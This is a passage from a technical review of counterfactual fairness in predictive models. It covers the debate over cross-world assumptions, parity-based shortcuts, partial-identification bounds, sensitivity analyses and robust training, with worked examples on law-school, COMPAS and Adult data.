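If headaches follow the same pattern as survival in Wu and Wang's two groups of patients, Q₁ is 20 percentage points in both groups, but Q₂ is 33 percent (0.2/0.6) in the first and 83 percent (0.5/0.6) in the second.

The difference matters in court. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a lawsuit by more than three thousand women who claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court found no proof that Lipitor can cause diabetes at doses up to 40 mg, and left the question open for 80 mg. It also found no proof that the drug had caused diabetes in the two cases chosen for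 closer attention.

A woman deciding whether to take a drug needs only two forecasts, her risk with it and her risk without it. If she has already taken it and fallen ill, finding out whether the drug caused her illness means comparing what happened with a world in which she didn't take it, which nobody can observe. Dawid and Musio conclude that only the second problem requires counterfactuals, and that its answers remain somewhat arbitrary. Dawid (2014) objects to using the same mathematical machinery for both problems. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid admits: "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me."

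Counterfactual fairness resembles the second problem. Applying it means starting from a woman's actual grades, which her sex has already affected, and working out what prediction she would have received as a man. Dawid's case for avoiding counterfactuals therefore does not apply to it, but his warning about arbitrary answers does.

Pearl replies that counterfactuals have empirical content. Physicists use Ohm's law to work out the voltage a resistor would have had at a different current, although they cannot measure the voltage at both currents at once. Pearl similarly interprets Q₂ as a prediction about the person's next headache. Researchers could test it by following people through many headaches, provided the people do not change. Pearl also argues that any practical consequences of an assumption can be used to test it, so an untestable assumption has no such consequences and is harmless.

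These arguments work less well for sex because, although most people get another headache, nobody goes through school again as the other sex. The dilemma also leaves out decisions whose consequences provide no evidence about the assumption. If the office gives the woman with a grade of 64 a counterfactual grade of 70 instead of 62, she may get a place she would otherwise have missed, but nothing that happens afterwards will show which grade she would have had as a man.

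Pearl distinguishes pragmatic empiricists, who use any helpful model but ask only testable questions, from dogmatic ones, who also ban untestable terms from their models. In Pearl's comparison, a dogmatic empiricist would have to give up negative numbers. Pragmatic empiricists can use potential outcomes to calculate average effects, but they can't ask what grade one woman would have received as a man, because the answer can't be tested.

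Dawid also doubts that a person's outcome under each treatment is fixed in advance. Dawid and Musio point out that if the noise in a structural causal model were a lasting trait, the same person would respond identically every time. They consider this unreasonable in most settings, so the noise must also include the circumstances of the occasion. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) accepts much of Dawid's criticism but uses it to build a different theory of counterfactuals rather than abandon them. Dawid and Musio's point about occasions supports the earlier objection that the QPA requires people to keep their luck as well as their talent.

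### Graphs that show one world at a time

A researcher can use potential outcomes and still avoid cross-world claims. In *Single World Intervention Graphs* (2013), Richardson and Robins show how to do this by splitting a variable in a causal graph. Take the graph A → E, where A is sex and E is education. To represent do(A = 1), one splits A into two parts. The first is the person's actual sex and keeps any arrows that point into A. The second has the fixed value 1 and keeps the arrows that point out. E becomes the potential outcome E(1):

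A   |   a = 1 → E(1)

No path connects A to E(1), so they are independent, and the distribution of E(1) in the whole population therefore equals the distribution of E among actual men. A second graph, with a = 0, contains E(0). Richardson and Robins deliberately put E(0) and E(1) in separate graphs, because even randomised experiments generally identify only the separate distributions of E(0) and E(1).

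Such a graph can still combine a person's actual treatment with their outcome under a different treatment. Richardson (2022), in *Introduction to Potential Outcomes*, imagines an experiment in which patients choose whether to swallow a pill. Whenever a patient swallows it, the experimenter immediately gives her a harmless drug that makes her vomit it up. The experimenter then knows both that she chose the treatment and how she fared without it.

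Richardson also counts the untestable assumptions that this approach avoids. The comparison is with Pearl's usual model, in which all noise terms are independent, including across worlds. For graphs in which every variable has two values and every pair has an arrow, the models leave these numbers free:

| Variables in the graph | Single-world model | Pearl's model with independent noise | Extra untestable constraints |
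|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 113 | 19 | 94 |
| 4 | 32,697 | 274 | 32,423 |

Even Pearl's model does not include the quantile preservation assumption (QPA). If the two variables are sex and whether a person passes or fails, one of the model's four free parameters is the share of people who would fail whichever sex they were. The records do not determine this share, but the QPA sets it to its largest possible value.

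Bartels's (2026) essay *Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions* moves further away from counterfactuals. Its graphs represent only the observed distribution and the distribution under an intervention, and do not serve as a bridge to potential outcomes.

Single-world graphs are enough for some fairness criteria. Suppose the office also records parents' education, W, which an applicant's sex does not affect. The office can require that among people with the same W, the predictions have the same distribution under do(A = 0) as under do(A = 1). If W accounts for every common cause of sex and the predictions, this is demographic parity within each of these groups. The office can make the groups as fine as it likes, as long as sex affects none of the traits that define them.

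Grades cannot define the groups in this way. A woman's actual grade is a value of E(0), but her prediction under do(A = 1) depends on E(1), and no single-world graph contains both E(0) and E(1).

An alternative that uses only single-world claims is to compare people who would have a grade of 64 as women with people who would have a grade of 64 as men. Silva calls this contrast nonsensical as a causal effect, because it compares different people who happen to have the same grade. In the first worked example, the woman and the man with identical records had noise terms that added up to 7 and −4, respectively.

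This supports the view of Loftus and colleagues that any non-trivial claim of fairness to an individual requires a cross-world model. Trivial cases include giving everyone the same prediction and using only traits that sex does not affect. Even in the second case, a missing arrow from sex to a trait must mean that sex has no effect on the trait for any individual, which Richardson and Robins distinguish from having no effect on average. In the earlier example of managers' ratings, only the average effect was absent.

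### The attempt to replace counterfactual fairness with parity

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that demographic parity is enough for fairness research. They prove that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity if the hidden variables are independent of the protected attribute. They also claim that a trivial modification makes a predictor that satisfies parity counterfactually fair.

They propose two simple rules for achieving parity, both of which start from an ordinary, possibly unfair prediction. If the predictions are normally distributed in each group, the first rule replaces a prediction p for someone in group a with

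μ + σ (p − μₐ) / σₐ

where μₐ and σₐ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and μ and σ are those of the whole population. The second rule works for any continuous distribution. It finds the person's rank within her group and gives her the prediction at the same rank in the whole population:

F⁻¹(Fₐ(p))

The published listing applies the inverse to the wrong function, but the accompanying description matches this formula. Both rules preserve the order of people within each group. Rosenblatt and Witter consider this desirable in itself. In their view, someone who does better than another member of her group under unfair conditions should also do better once those conditions are gone.

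They tested the rules on the law-school data, with four groups defined by race and sex. The last column shows the p-value from a test for differences between the groups' predictions, and a small value is evidence against parity.

| Method | Typical error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with all variables | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| Same, without race and sex | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Hidden "knowledge" | 0.936 | 0.951 |
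| Additive noise | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| First simple rule | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Second simple rule | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The two simple rules satisfied parity with smaller errors than the method based on hidden knowledge. The additive method had an even smaller error but failed the parity test. Rosenblatt and Witter call it ostensibly counterfactually fair, but Silva objects that this means little if the causal model is wrong. In an appendix to the original article, Kusner and colleagues had already noted that an additive equation implies parity when the predictor uses only the recovered noise, and that data can falsify this implication. The failed test is therefore evidence against the additive equations or the assumption that race and sex are independent of the noise, not against the definition of counterfactual fairness.

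Rosenblatt and Witter prove that parity leads to counterfactual fairness by defining the hidden variable as the original prediction and having the new predictor return that variable. Since the original predictor satisfies parity, the hidden variable is independent of the protected attribute. Changing the attribute leaves the hidden variable unchanged, so the prediction stays the same.

For example, the earlier rule reversed the sign of the noise sum for men, so the woman whose prediction was 7 would have received −7 as a man. The proof nevertheless treats the 7 as a trait she would keep. Silva describes this mistake as confusing a mathematical construct with a hidden variable that has a causal meaning.

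Rosenblatt and Witter say that they start without a causal model and "can build a causal model of our choice". Read this way, their theorem is correct but weak. If a predictor satisfies parity, one can link each woman to a man with the same prediction, and the predictor is then counterfactually fair in a model that reproduces the distribution of features in each group. Silva points out that someone else can choose a model that fits the data equally well but makes the predictor unfair. Linking women and men at random produces such a model, unless the predictor gives everyone the same prediction. Parity therefore shows that a predictor could be counterfactually fair, but whether it is depends on how the worlds are linked.

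Silva's own counterexample is the standardised score discussed earlier, which is the number of standard deviations a person is above her group's mean. This score satisfies parity for any r. If r = 0.5, someone with a score of 1 has a counterfactual score with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, so she has a 28 percent chance of scoring below average in the other world. People's actual and counterfactual scores differ by 0.8 on average. The first simple rule only rescales this kind of score, so it has the same weakness.

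The other half of the claimed equivalence also has exceptions. Suppose religion is the protected attribute and the region where people grow up affects their religion. A predictor that uses only region is counterfactually fair, because changing someone's religion would not change where they grew up. But parity fails if the religions are unevenly spread across the regions. Silva concludes that neither criterion implies the other, "not even approximately".

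Silva also questions the value of preserving order. Rosenblatt and Witter compared how six methods ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men. The men's order was the same under the two simple rules and the full linear model but changed greatly under the other three. Silva expected this, since the methods use different information and first-year grades are hard to predict. When Silva applied the second simple rule once to actual grades and once to predicted grades, the two orders agreed only weakly. An office that wants to preserve an order must decide which one, and Silva sees no reason to prefer the order produced by an unfair predictor.

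### What parity needs in addition

With one continuous feature X, we can work out exactly what would close the gap. We assume again that A has no causes, and let U be a person's rank on X within her group. Any predictor that uses X and A is then a function g₀(U) for people with A = 0 and g₁(U) for people with A = 1.

Parity requires g₀(U) and g₁(U) to have the same distribution. Under the QPA, a person has the same U in both worlds, so counterfactual fairness requires g₀(U) = g₁(U) for each person. The second requirement is stronger. For example, let

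g₀(U) = U

g₁(U) = 1 − U

Both predictions are uniform between 0 and 1, so parity holds. But someone at the 0.9 quantile gets a prediction of 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other, and on average a person's two predictions differ by 0.5. People keep their ranks here, and the unfairness comes entirely from the predictor.

Rosenblatt and Witter use a similar rule to show that counterfactual fairness need not preserve order. In their example, each person is either charming or not, but this trait is hidden. Short people succeed if they are charming, and tall people succeed if they are not. They call the rule counterfactually fair because each person is equally likely to be charming or not, and so has a 50 percent chance of success at either height. But given a person's actual charm, changing her height always reverses the result. The rule meets the definition only because the definition compares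 distributions and the records don't show who is charming. It fails the stricter version, which requires a person's predictions at the two heights to be equal with probability one. Silva regards cases where the two versions disagree as essentially useless in practice.

Requiring the score to increase with rank in both groups excludes such reversals. The QPA, parity and this requirement together give counterfactual fairness:

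1. Choose any value y. Because g₀ increases, the people with A = 0 whose prediction is at most y are those with ranks from 0 up to some cut-off t₀(y). Ranks are uniform, so their share of the group is t₀(y). For people with A = 1, the share is likewise t₁(y).
2. By parity, the shares are equal, so t₀(y) = t₁(y) for every y.
3. The two functions therefore pass every value y at the same rank. They can differ only at isolated jumps, which have probability zero.
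4. By the QPA, each person has the same rank in both worlds, so she gets the same prediction.

Dropping any one of the conditions breaks the result:

| Condition that fails | Example |
|---|---|
| QPA | Standardised score with r = 0.5 |
| Parity | U in one group and U + 0.1 in the other |
| Score increases with rank in both groups | U in one group and 1 − U in the other |

The converse also holds if the score strictly increases with rank in both groups and satisfies parity. In that case, g₀ and g₁ are the same strictly increasing function, so equal predictions imply equal ranks, and the score is counterfactually fair only if the QPA is true. Therefore, with one feature and an original prediction that strictly increases with it, the simple rules of Rosenblatt and Witter are counterfactually fair only under the QPA, even though they appear to avoid it.

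Silva accepts that some set of counterfactual assumptions might turn parity into a way of building counterfactually fair predictors, but doubts that this would make anyone's work easier. The three conditions are such a set, and they do make the calculation easier. An office can correct the predictions without estimating each feature's counterfactual value, though it still relies on the cross-world assumption.

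The shortcut does not extend to several features. Suppose that women's grades and test scores, measured from the average, are e₁ and 2e₂, and that men's are 2e₁ and e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal noise terms that would stay the same if a person's sex were different. The QPA holds because each person would keep the same rank on both features. If the office predicts success by adding the two features, the predictions increase with both ranks, and parity holds because they are normal with mean 0 and variance 5 in both groups. Yet a woman with e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 0 gets a prediction of 1, and as a man she would get 2, which moves her from the 0.67 quantile to the 0.81 quantile of the predictions.

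The two simple rules would not change these predictions, because the groups already have the same distribution. The fairadapt method would remove the difference by changing each feature before making the prediction. With women as the baseline, the man's record of (2, 0) becomes (1, 0), so both get a prediction of 1.

### Parity among people of equal ability

Generali Lince and colleagues accept Silva's conclusion that overall parity is insufficient, but show that a narrower form of parity can be equivalent to counterfactual fairness. For the students in their earlier example, whose ability V is independent of gender A, they prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if, for every ability v and every value y,

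P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a′)

The proof depends on constructing the counterfactual by keeping a student's ability but redrawing her features, even when her gender is unchanged. Both sides of the definition therefore depend on her record only through her ability, so the definition reduces to parity at each level of ability.

If they kept her actual features on one side, that side would be a single number. To match it, the predictor would have to give the same prediction to everyone of equal ability.

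An example with invented numbers shows the difference from the QPA. At one level of ability, ordinary predictions are spread evenly from 50 to 60 for women and from 60 to 80 for men, and the groups are equally large. A woman with a prediction of 56 is at the 0.6 quantile. The prediction for men at that quantile is 72, so the most accurate fair predictor gives her the average of the two, 64. Fair predictions range from 55 to 70 for both genders. As a man, she would have new luck and could get any prediction in that range. Under the QPA, she would keep her rank among students of equal ability and get 64 again.

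The cross-world assumption is thus that a student has the same ability in both worlds and that her luck in one is unrelated to her luck in the other. The second part, like the QPA, is a choice of coupling. It fits Dawid and Musio's view that outcomes vary from one occasion to the next, but no experiment on gender could confirm it. The formula itself contains no cross-world term, and an office that could measure ability directly could use ordinary records to check whether the formula holds. The office would need the cross-world assumption, however, to conclude that a student is treated as she would have been with a different gender.

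The estimator corrects the output of an existing predictor without retraining it and does not need the students' actual outcomes:

1. Recover each student's ability and divide the ability scale into L equal intervals.
2. Estimate the distribution of predictions for each gender within each interval, using separate halves of the data for the ranks and for the values at those ranks.
3. Correct a new student's prediction as in the example above, using her interval in place of her exact ability.

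When n students are divided into L intervals, wide intervals mix students of different ability, which causes an error of about 1/L. Narrow intervals contain few students, which causes an error of about √(L/n). The two errors are equal, at about n^(−1/3), when L is about the cube root of n. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, this means 10 intervals for 1,000 students and 100 for a million.

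Generali Lince and colleagues measure unfairness by the squared distance between the groups' predictions at equal ability. They prove that, with high probability, the remaining unfairness is at most of order (log n / n)^(1/3) if the distribution of predictions changes smoothly with ability. They also prove that, in general, no method can approach the most accurate fair predictor faster than n^(−1/3). Halving an error that shrinks at this rate takes about eight times as much data.

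An office can also accept some unfairness in return for accuracy. If it allows a share α of the original unfairness, the best predictor gives weight √α to the unconstrained prediction and 1 − √α to the fair one. An equal mixture keeps a quarter of the unfairness and has a quarter of the fair predictor's excess squared error.

A simulation shows how overall parity can go wrong. Ability is uniform between 0 and 1. A single feature equals ability plus noise in one group and minus ability plus noise in the other, and the outcome is almost equal to the feature. The feature therefore averages 0.5 in the first group and −0.5 in the second. Enforcing overall parity lowers every prediction in the first group by 0.5 and raises every prediction in the second by 0.5. At an ability of 1, the average prediction is then 0.5 in the first group and −0.5 in the second, and at an ability of 0 it is the reverse.

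In this simulation, a method that enforced overall parity removed the gap between the groups but left 25 percent of the unfairness at equal ability. The new method removed both, but its error was 101 times that of the uncorrected model, compared with 85 times for the parity method. These multiples are large because the uncorrected model predicts the outcome almost perfectly.

Generali Lince and colleagues then used the law-school data, limited to Black and White students. They estimated ability once with the causal model of Kusner and colleagues and once with a neural network. All figures are relative to the uncorrected predictor.

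| Ability estimated with | Method | Error | Unfairness at equal ability | Overall parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Predict from ability alone | 1.09 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Causal model | Overall parity | 1.05 | 8.8% | 0.46% |
| Causal model | Parity at equal ability | 1.05 | 0.91% | 0.15% |
| Neural network | Predict from ability alone | 1.00 | 40% | 69% |
| Neural network | Overall parity | 1.02 | 1,660% | 0.68% |
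| Neural network | Parity at equal ability | 1.00 | 20% | 77% |

With the causal model, the new method reduced unfairness at equal ability far more than enforcing overall parity did, with almost the same error. With the neural network, the new method left 77 percent of the overall gap between Black and White students. Enforcing overall parity on the network made unfairness at equal ability more than sixteen times as large.

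If ability were independent of race, parity at every level of ability would produce overall parity. The remaining gap suggests that the neural network's estimate of ability was correlated with race. Students with equal estimates would then already have had similar predictions, so the method would have had little to correct. Generali Lince and colleagues list this as a limitation. An office can detect such a correlation in its records, but it cannot learn from them whether a student's ability would have been the same if her race had been different.

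## What can be concluded without the assumption

An office that does not want to assume a particular link between the actual and counterfactual worlds can still report every answer about an individual that fits the data, show how the answer changes with the assumed link, or train a predictor that is nearly fair under several links.

### The range for a yes-or-no variable

In the earlier test example, 50 percent of people pass with A = 0 and 40 percent with A = 1. Let q be the share of people who would fail with A = 1 but pass with A = 0. The two pass rates then fix the other shares:

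| | Pass with A = 0 | Fail with A = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass with A = 1 | 0.5 − q | q − 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fail with A = 1 | q | 0.6 − q | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so q lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The probability that someone with A = 1 who failed would have passed if A had been 0 is q/0.6, which gives the range from 1/6 to 5/6 mentioned earlier.

The QPA gives the lower end, where q = 0.1 and nobody would pass only with A = 1. For a yes-or-no variable, the assumption therefore means that A = 1 never helps anyone pass. People who know the setting may find that easier to debate than a claim about ranks.

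Traits that A does not affect can narrow the range. Suppose half the applicants have parents who went to university, and these applicants pass at rates of 90 percent with A = 0 and 80 percent with A = 1. The other half pass at rates of 10 percent and 0 percent. Among people with A = 1 who failed, those with university-educated parents would have passed under A = 0 with a probability between 1/2 and 1. For the rest, the probability is exactly 1/10. The range for everyone with A = 1 who failed shrinks to between 1/6 and 1/4.

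### Exact values of a continuous variable

Bounds of this kind do not limit the counterfactual education of a person with exactly 13 years of education. In the education example, about 0.5 percent of people with A = 1 have between 12.99 and 13.01 years. If A were 0 for everyone with A = 1, their education would have a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2. The people near 13 years could make up any 0.5 percent of that distribution, including the part above 19.2 years or the part below 8.8. As the interval around 13 narrows, the part they make up can shrink towards any single value.

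The data are more informative about large groups. About 84 percent of people with A = 1 have at most 13 years, and 31 percent of all people with A = 1 would have at least 15 years with A = 0. So between 18 and 37 percent of those with at most 13 years would have reached 15 with A = 0.

Assuming smooth equations is not enough on its own to narrow down a person's counterfactual outcome. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, prove that if an outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value and may depend smoothly on two or more noise terms, a person's expected counterfactual outcome can lie anywhere between those limits. If the outcome instead strictly increases or decreases with a single noise term, only two values are possible, one at the same rank and one at the reversed rank. For the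 person with 13 years, these are 16 and 12, respectively.

### Bounds on unfairness

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, bound the unfairness of a decision rule. They assume discrete variables, a known causal graph and no hidden common causes, and describe a person by a profile, a chosen list of recorded traits. They ask how likely people with a given profile would be to get a positive decision if A were different. They prove that the graph and the data determine this probability if and only if the profile contains no trait that A affects and that itself affects the decision. For example, the probability can be determined for a profile of age and parents' education, but not for a profile that includes grades if the office uses grades.

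In the second case, they calculate bounds by assuming the most and the least favourable counterfactual values for these traits. Suppose an office admits 80 percent of people who pass the test and 30 percent of those who fail. A person with A = 1 who failed has a 30 percent chance of admission. With A = 0, her chance would have been between 30 and 80 percent, which is 0 to 50 percentage points higher.

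This range is wider than it needs to be, because it ignores the pass rate in the other group. Using the probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6 narrows it to between 8 and 42 points. Wu, Zhang and Wu call a rule fair if the change is at most some threshold, usually 5 points, for every profile. An auditor can report a rule as fair if the whole range lies within the threshold, unfair if the whole range lies outside it, and undetermined otherwise. The wider range leaves this rule undetermined, but the narrower one lies entirely above 5 points, so the rule is unfair whatever the link between the worlds.

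They checked their bounds on 100,000 artificial records from a model with known equations. The verdicts in the last column apply the 5-point threshold.

| Profile | Bounds on the change (points) | True change | Verdict from the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 to 39.9 | 32.8 | Unfair |
| 2 | 17.7 to 47.1 | 46.7 | Unfair |
| 3 | −8.2 to 14.7 | −3.8 | Undetermined |
| 4 | 14.5 to 37.4 | 14.5 | Unfair |

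Wu, Zhang and Wu also adjust an existing classifier so that its bounds stay within the threshold while its decisions change as little as possible. On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, this lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression from 77.2 to 69.5 percent. A classifier restricted to traits that sex does not affect reached 66.9 percent. A method that assumed additive noise reached 73.9 percent but exceeded the threshold for some profiles. They count 65,123 records. The data set has 48,842, and the difference is exactly the size of its standard test file. They probably included that file twice, so some people may appear in both the training and the test data.

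*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to effects along chosen paths in the graph and finds the bounds by constrained optimisation. These calculations quickly become large. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no direct causes can respond to them in 256 ways, and the optimisation has to consider combinations of these responses for all variables. *Canonical Domain Reduction for Partial Counterfactual Identification* (Choe, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reduces the size of the problem by dropping distinctions that don't affect the answer.

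### Probabilities instead of bounds

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, draw thousands of causal models that fit the records, calculate the unfairness in each, and report the range that covers 95 percent of the draws. They applied this to COMPAS risk scores, using a graph that they derived partly from the data and partly from background knowledge. For women, they estimated how being male would change the chance of a score above 5 on the ten-point scale:

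| Charge | Prior offences | Change if she had been male (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | At most 2 | 8 to 47 |
| Felony | At most 2 | −6 to 31 |
| Misdemeanour | More than 2 | −36 to 7 |
| Felony | More than 2 | −41 to −2 |

An auditor could report that, as men, the first group would probably have received high scores more often and the last group less often, without stating a direction for the other two groups.

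These ranges depend on the prior, the probabilities the analyst assigned to the models before seeing the data, so they are not strict bounds. More records would not remove that dependence, for the same reason that a billion records would leave beliefs about the correlation r unchanged.

The choice of causal graph can matter even more than the assumption that links the factual and counterfactual worlds. Rho and colleagues found that race had a counterfactual effect of exactly zero, because their graph has no directed path from race to the score. In the graph that Plečko and Meinshausen assumed for the COMPAS data, race affects prior offences. Rho and colleagues attribute a gap of 23 to 28 percentage points in the chance of a high score to common causes of race and the score, and argue that this gap should also count as unfair.

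Kim, Cho and Lee (2026) argue in *Beyond Bounds* that bounds are often too wide to be useful. They therefore calculate the probability that a predictor is counterfactually fair, given a stated prior over the models that fit the data. Suppose the office admits 60 percent of people who pass and 40 percent of those who fail. For someone with A = 1 who failed, the change is between 3 and 17 points. If every value of q from 0.1 to 0.5 is equally likely, the probability that the change is at most 5 points is 12.5 percent. If the prior puts all its weight on the QPA, that probability is 100 percent. An auditor who reports such a figure should therefore publish the prior too, and preferably the figures under other priors.

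### Fairness only for people whom the attribute does not affect

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness on Principal Stratum*, propose a weaker criterion than counterfactual fairness, called principal counterfactual fairness. It requires the same decision in the actual and counterfactual worlds only for people whose own outcome does not depend on the protected attribute. For example, a college should not treat applicants with a leg disability differently, but a coach choosing runners may reasonably consider the disability. The criterion uses principal strata, which are groups of people defined by their potential outcomes. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, had used strata defined by how a decision would affect a person.

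Nobody can observe who belongs to the protected stratum, since membership depends on outcomes in both worlds. Suppose the outcome is passing the test in the first example. The share of people with the same result in both worlds is (0.5 − q) + (0.6 − q) = 1.1 − 2q. The criterion could therefore cover from 10 to 90 percent of people, and the QPA gives 90 percent. Li and colleagues derive bounds on unfairness within the stratum and adjust an existing predictor to satisfy the criterion while changing as few decisions as possible. Their experiments on synthetic and real data suggest that the adjustment works.

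The criterion also has a moral drawback when the outcome itself reflects discrimination. If biased teaching caused a woman to fail a course she would have passed as a man, her sex affected her outcome, so the criterion no longer requires the college to treat her as it would have if she were a man. An auditor should report how many people the criterion might leave out, as well as how those it covers are treated.

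### Varying the correlation

When bounds are too wide, an analyst can vary the unknown link and watch the answer change. This is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose a job requires 15 years of education, and consider again the person with A = 1 and 13 years. If her education in the two worlds is jointly normal with correlation r, the chance that she would have met the requirement with A = 0 is:

| r | Chance of at least 15 years |
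|---|---|
| 1 (QPA true) | 100% |
| 0.9 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 31% |
| −1 | 0% |

For r = 0.9, her expected education is 15.8 years with a standard deviation of 0.87, so the required 15 years is 0.92 standard deviations below the mean. She would certainly have met the requirement under the QPA, but with even this small departure from the assumption, the chance that she would have missed it is about one in five.

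The chance that she would have qualified rises steadily with r, so an auditor can report the value of r at which a conclusion changes, and readers can judge whether that value is plausible. The chance is above 50 percent if r is above 0.5, but it reaches 90 percent only if r is at least 0.94. If lasting traits account for 70 percent of the variation in the noise and luck for the rest, as in the earlier discussion of effort, r is 0.7 and the chance is 61 percent.

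The table covers only links that make the two values jointly normal, so it excludes, for example, a population in which half the people keep their ranks and half reverse them.

### Limiting the curvature

Melnychuk and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis that does not require normal distributions. Two square maps illustrate the idea, one for A = 1 and one for A = 0. On each map, the coordinates are two noise terms and the height at each point is the outcome. A contour line joins points of equal height. If a person has A = 1, her actual outcome determines which contour she is on in the first map, but not where on it. Her possible counterfactual outcomes are the heights in the second map of all the points on that contour.

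She has a single counterfactual outcome if the contours on the two maps coincide, and many if they cross. Extreme answers arise when contours in the second map bend closely around her contour in the first, so that most of her contour lies on very high or very low ground. Melnychuk and colleagues therefore set an upper limit, κ, on how sharply any contour may bend. A limit of κ = 1 allows no bend tighter than a circle whose radius equals the side of the square. They prove that any finite limit excludes the most extreme answers.

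Even κ = 0, which requires straight contours, leaves a wide range of possible answers, because straight lines can run in different directions on the two maps. For the person with 13 years of education, the paper's formula puts her expected education with A = 0 between about 11.8 and 16.2 years. This range includes both the rank-preserving answer of 16 and the rank-reversing answer of 12, so it does not show whether A = 1 reduced her education. The abstract describes existing single-answer methods as the special case of zero curvature, but getting their answer requires a further assumption.

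In practice, nobody can calculate the exact bounds for a given κ. Melnychuk and colleagues approximate them with a neural network that is penalized for curved contours. The exact relation between the penalty and κ is unknown. In tests on two synthetic data sets with 1,000 records per group, a stronger penalty moved the bounds towards the rank-preserving and rank-reversing answers, and a weaker one moved them towards the full range of outcomes. The bounds were sometimes too narrow for a distribution with several peaks, a serious fault in a method meant to find the worst case. An auditor could report how the range widens as the penalty falls, but could not guarantee that it contains the true value. The correlation r is also easier to discuss with people outside statistics than the curvature of contours between unobserved noise terms.

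The worst case can also guide training. A 2026 conference paper listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning describes a method that estimates counterfactuals with a generative network and penalises a predictor for its worst-case counterfactual unfairness.

### Hidden common causes are a separate problem

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) vary a different correlation, p, between the noise terms of two variables in the same world. An unrecorded talent that raises both grades and test scores would make p positive.

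| | Correlation r | Correlation p |
|---|---|---|
| What it relates | One person's education in two worlds | The noise in education and the noise in the test score, in one world |
| What could provide evidence | No experiment on A | A lottery for extra schooling |

Kilbertus and colleagues assume additive noise that stays the same when A changes. This fixes r at 1, so their analysis cannot show what happens if people do not keep their ranks.

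The method first fits a model with p = 0 and trains a predictor on its noise terms. It then fits a second model with a different p, uses it to generate each person's counterfactual record, and feeds that record to the predictor. The average squared difference between a person's two predictions measures the unfairness. An auditor could report the largest unfairness for any p up to a chosen limit, or the smallest p at which unfairness becomes unacceptable.

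In the law-school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, then stayed fairly level until p was near 0.9. Two ordinary predictors, one using race as an input and one not, scored worse at every value of p. The comparison is uneven because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness as their distance from the fair predictor, not as the difference between a person's predictions in two worlds. They also tested the method on a 2014 survey of British National Health Service staff, predicting health from three measures of job satisfaction. Unfairness again rose for small correlations and then levelled off.

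The measured unfairness probably comes from imperfectly fitted equations, because hidden correlation alone does not explain it. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect the same cause for the jump near zero. Suppose the noise terms N₁ for grades and N₂ for test scores are normal with variance 1 and correlation p. Then N₂ = pN₁ + e, where e is independent of N₁, and an exact regression of test scores on grades and race leaves e as its residual. Changing race alters neither N₁ nor e, so a predictor based on them stays counterfactually fair for any p. Correlated noise does more harm when the analyst wrongly leaves out the arrow from race to test scores, because the residual then depends on race.

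### Fairness under several causal models

Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, propose training one predictor to be nearly fair under every model on a list. Requiring exact fairness under all of them would usually be too strict. In the education example, a person with A = 1 and 13 years corresponds to someone with A = 0 and 16 years if ranks stay the same, and to someone with A = 0 and 12 years if they reverse. A predictor that is exactly fair under both models must give all three the same prediction. The person with 12 years also corresponds to someone with A = 1 and 11 years under rank preservation, so people one standard deviation above and below their group's mean must get the same prediction. Adding a model in which ranks are unrelated forces the predictor to give everyone the same prediction.

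Russell and colleagues therefore allow a small difference ε. For each model on the list, a person with the record x and her counterfactual record x′ must satisfy

|f(x, a) − f(x′, a′)| ≤ ε

where f is the predictor. If the model gives a distribution of counterfactual records instead of a single one, the condition must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. During training, the predictor minimises

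average prediction error + λ · (sum over models of the average excess)

where a person's excess is the amount by which her difference exceeds ε, or zero if it doesn't. A larger λ puts more weight on fairness.

Suppose a prediction rises by 0.05 for each year of education after the fairadapt correction. If the list includes rank reversal, the person with 13 years of education has corrected values of 16 and 12 in the two worlds, so her predictions differ by 0.2. To keep the difference within ε = 0.05, the office would have to reduce the slope to 0.0125 per year, and further for people with more unusual values.

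Russell and colleagues tested two pairs of models. For law students, they reused the additive and hidden-knowledge models of Kusner and colleagues. For COMPAS, the two models differed in whether the type of crime, prior offences and juvenile felonies affect the risk score. They chose the smallest λ at which the condition held for 95 percent of people under both models. In the law-school data, prediction error rose as ε shrank, and lay between the error of an unconstrained predictor and that of one that gives everyone the same prediction. In the COMPAS data, the method was clearly more accurate than constant predictions even with a strict δ, and approached the accuracy of the unconstrained classifier as ε grew. They present accuracy as a curve over ε and δ because the loss of accuracy depends on how much unfairness the office tolerates.

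Neither pair of models included one that reversed ranks or otherwise deliberately changed the link between worlds. An office worried about the QPA would have to add such models itself. It could use the approach of Generali Lince and colleagues, which keeps only a student's ability and redraws her luck.

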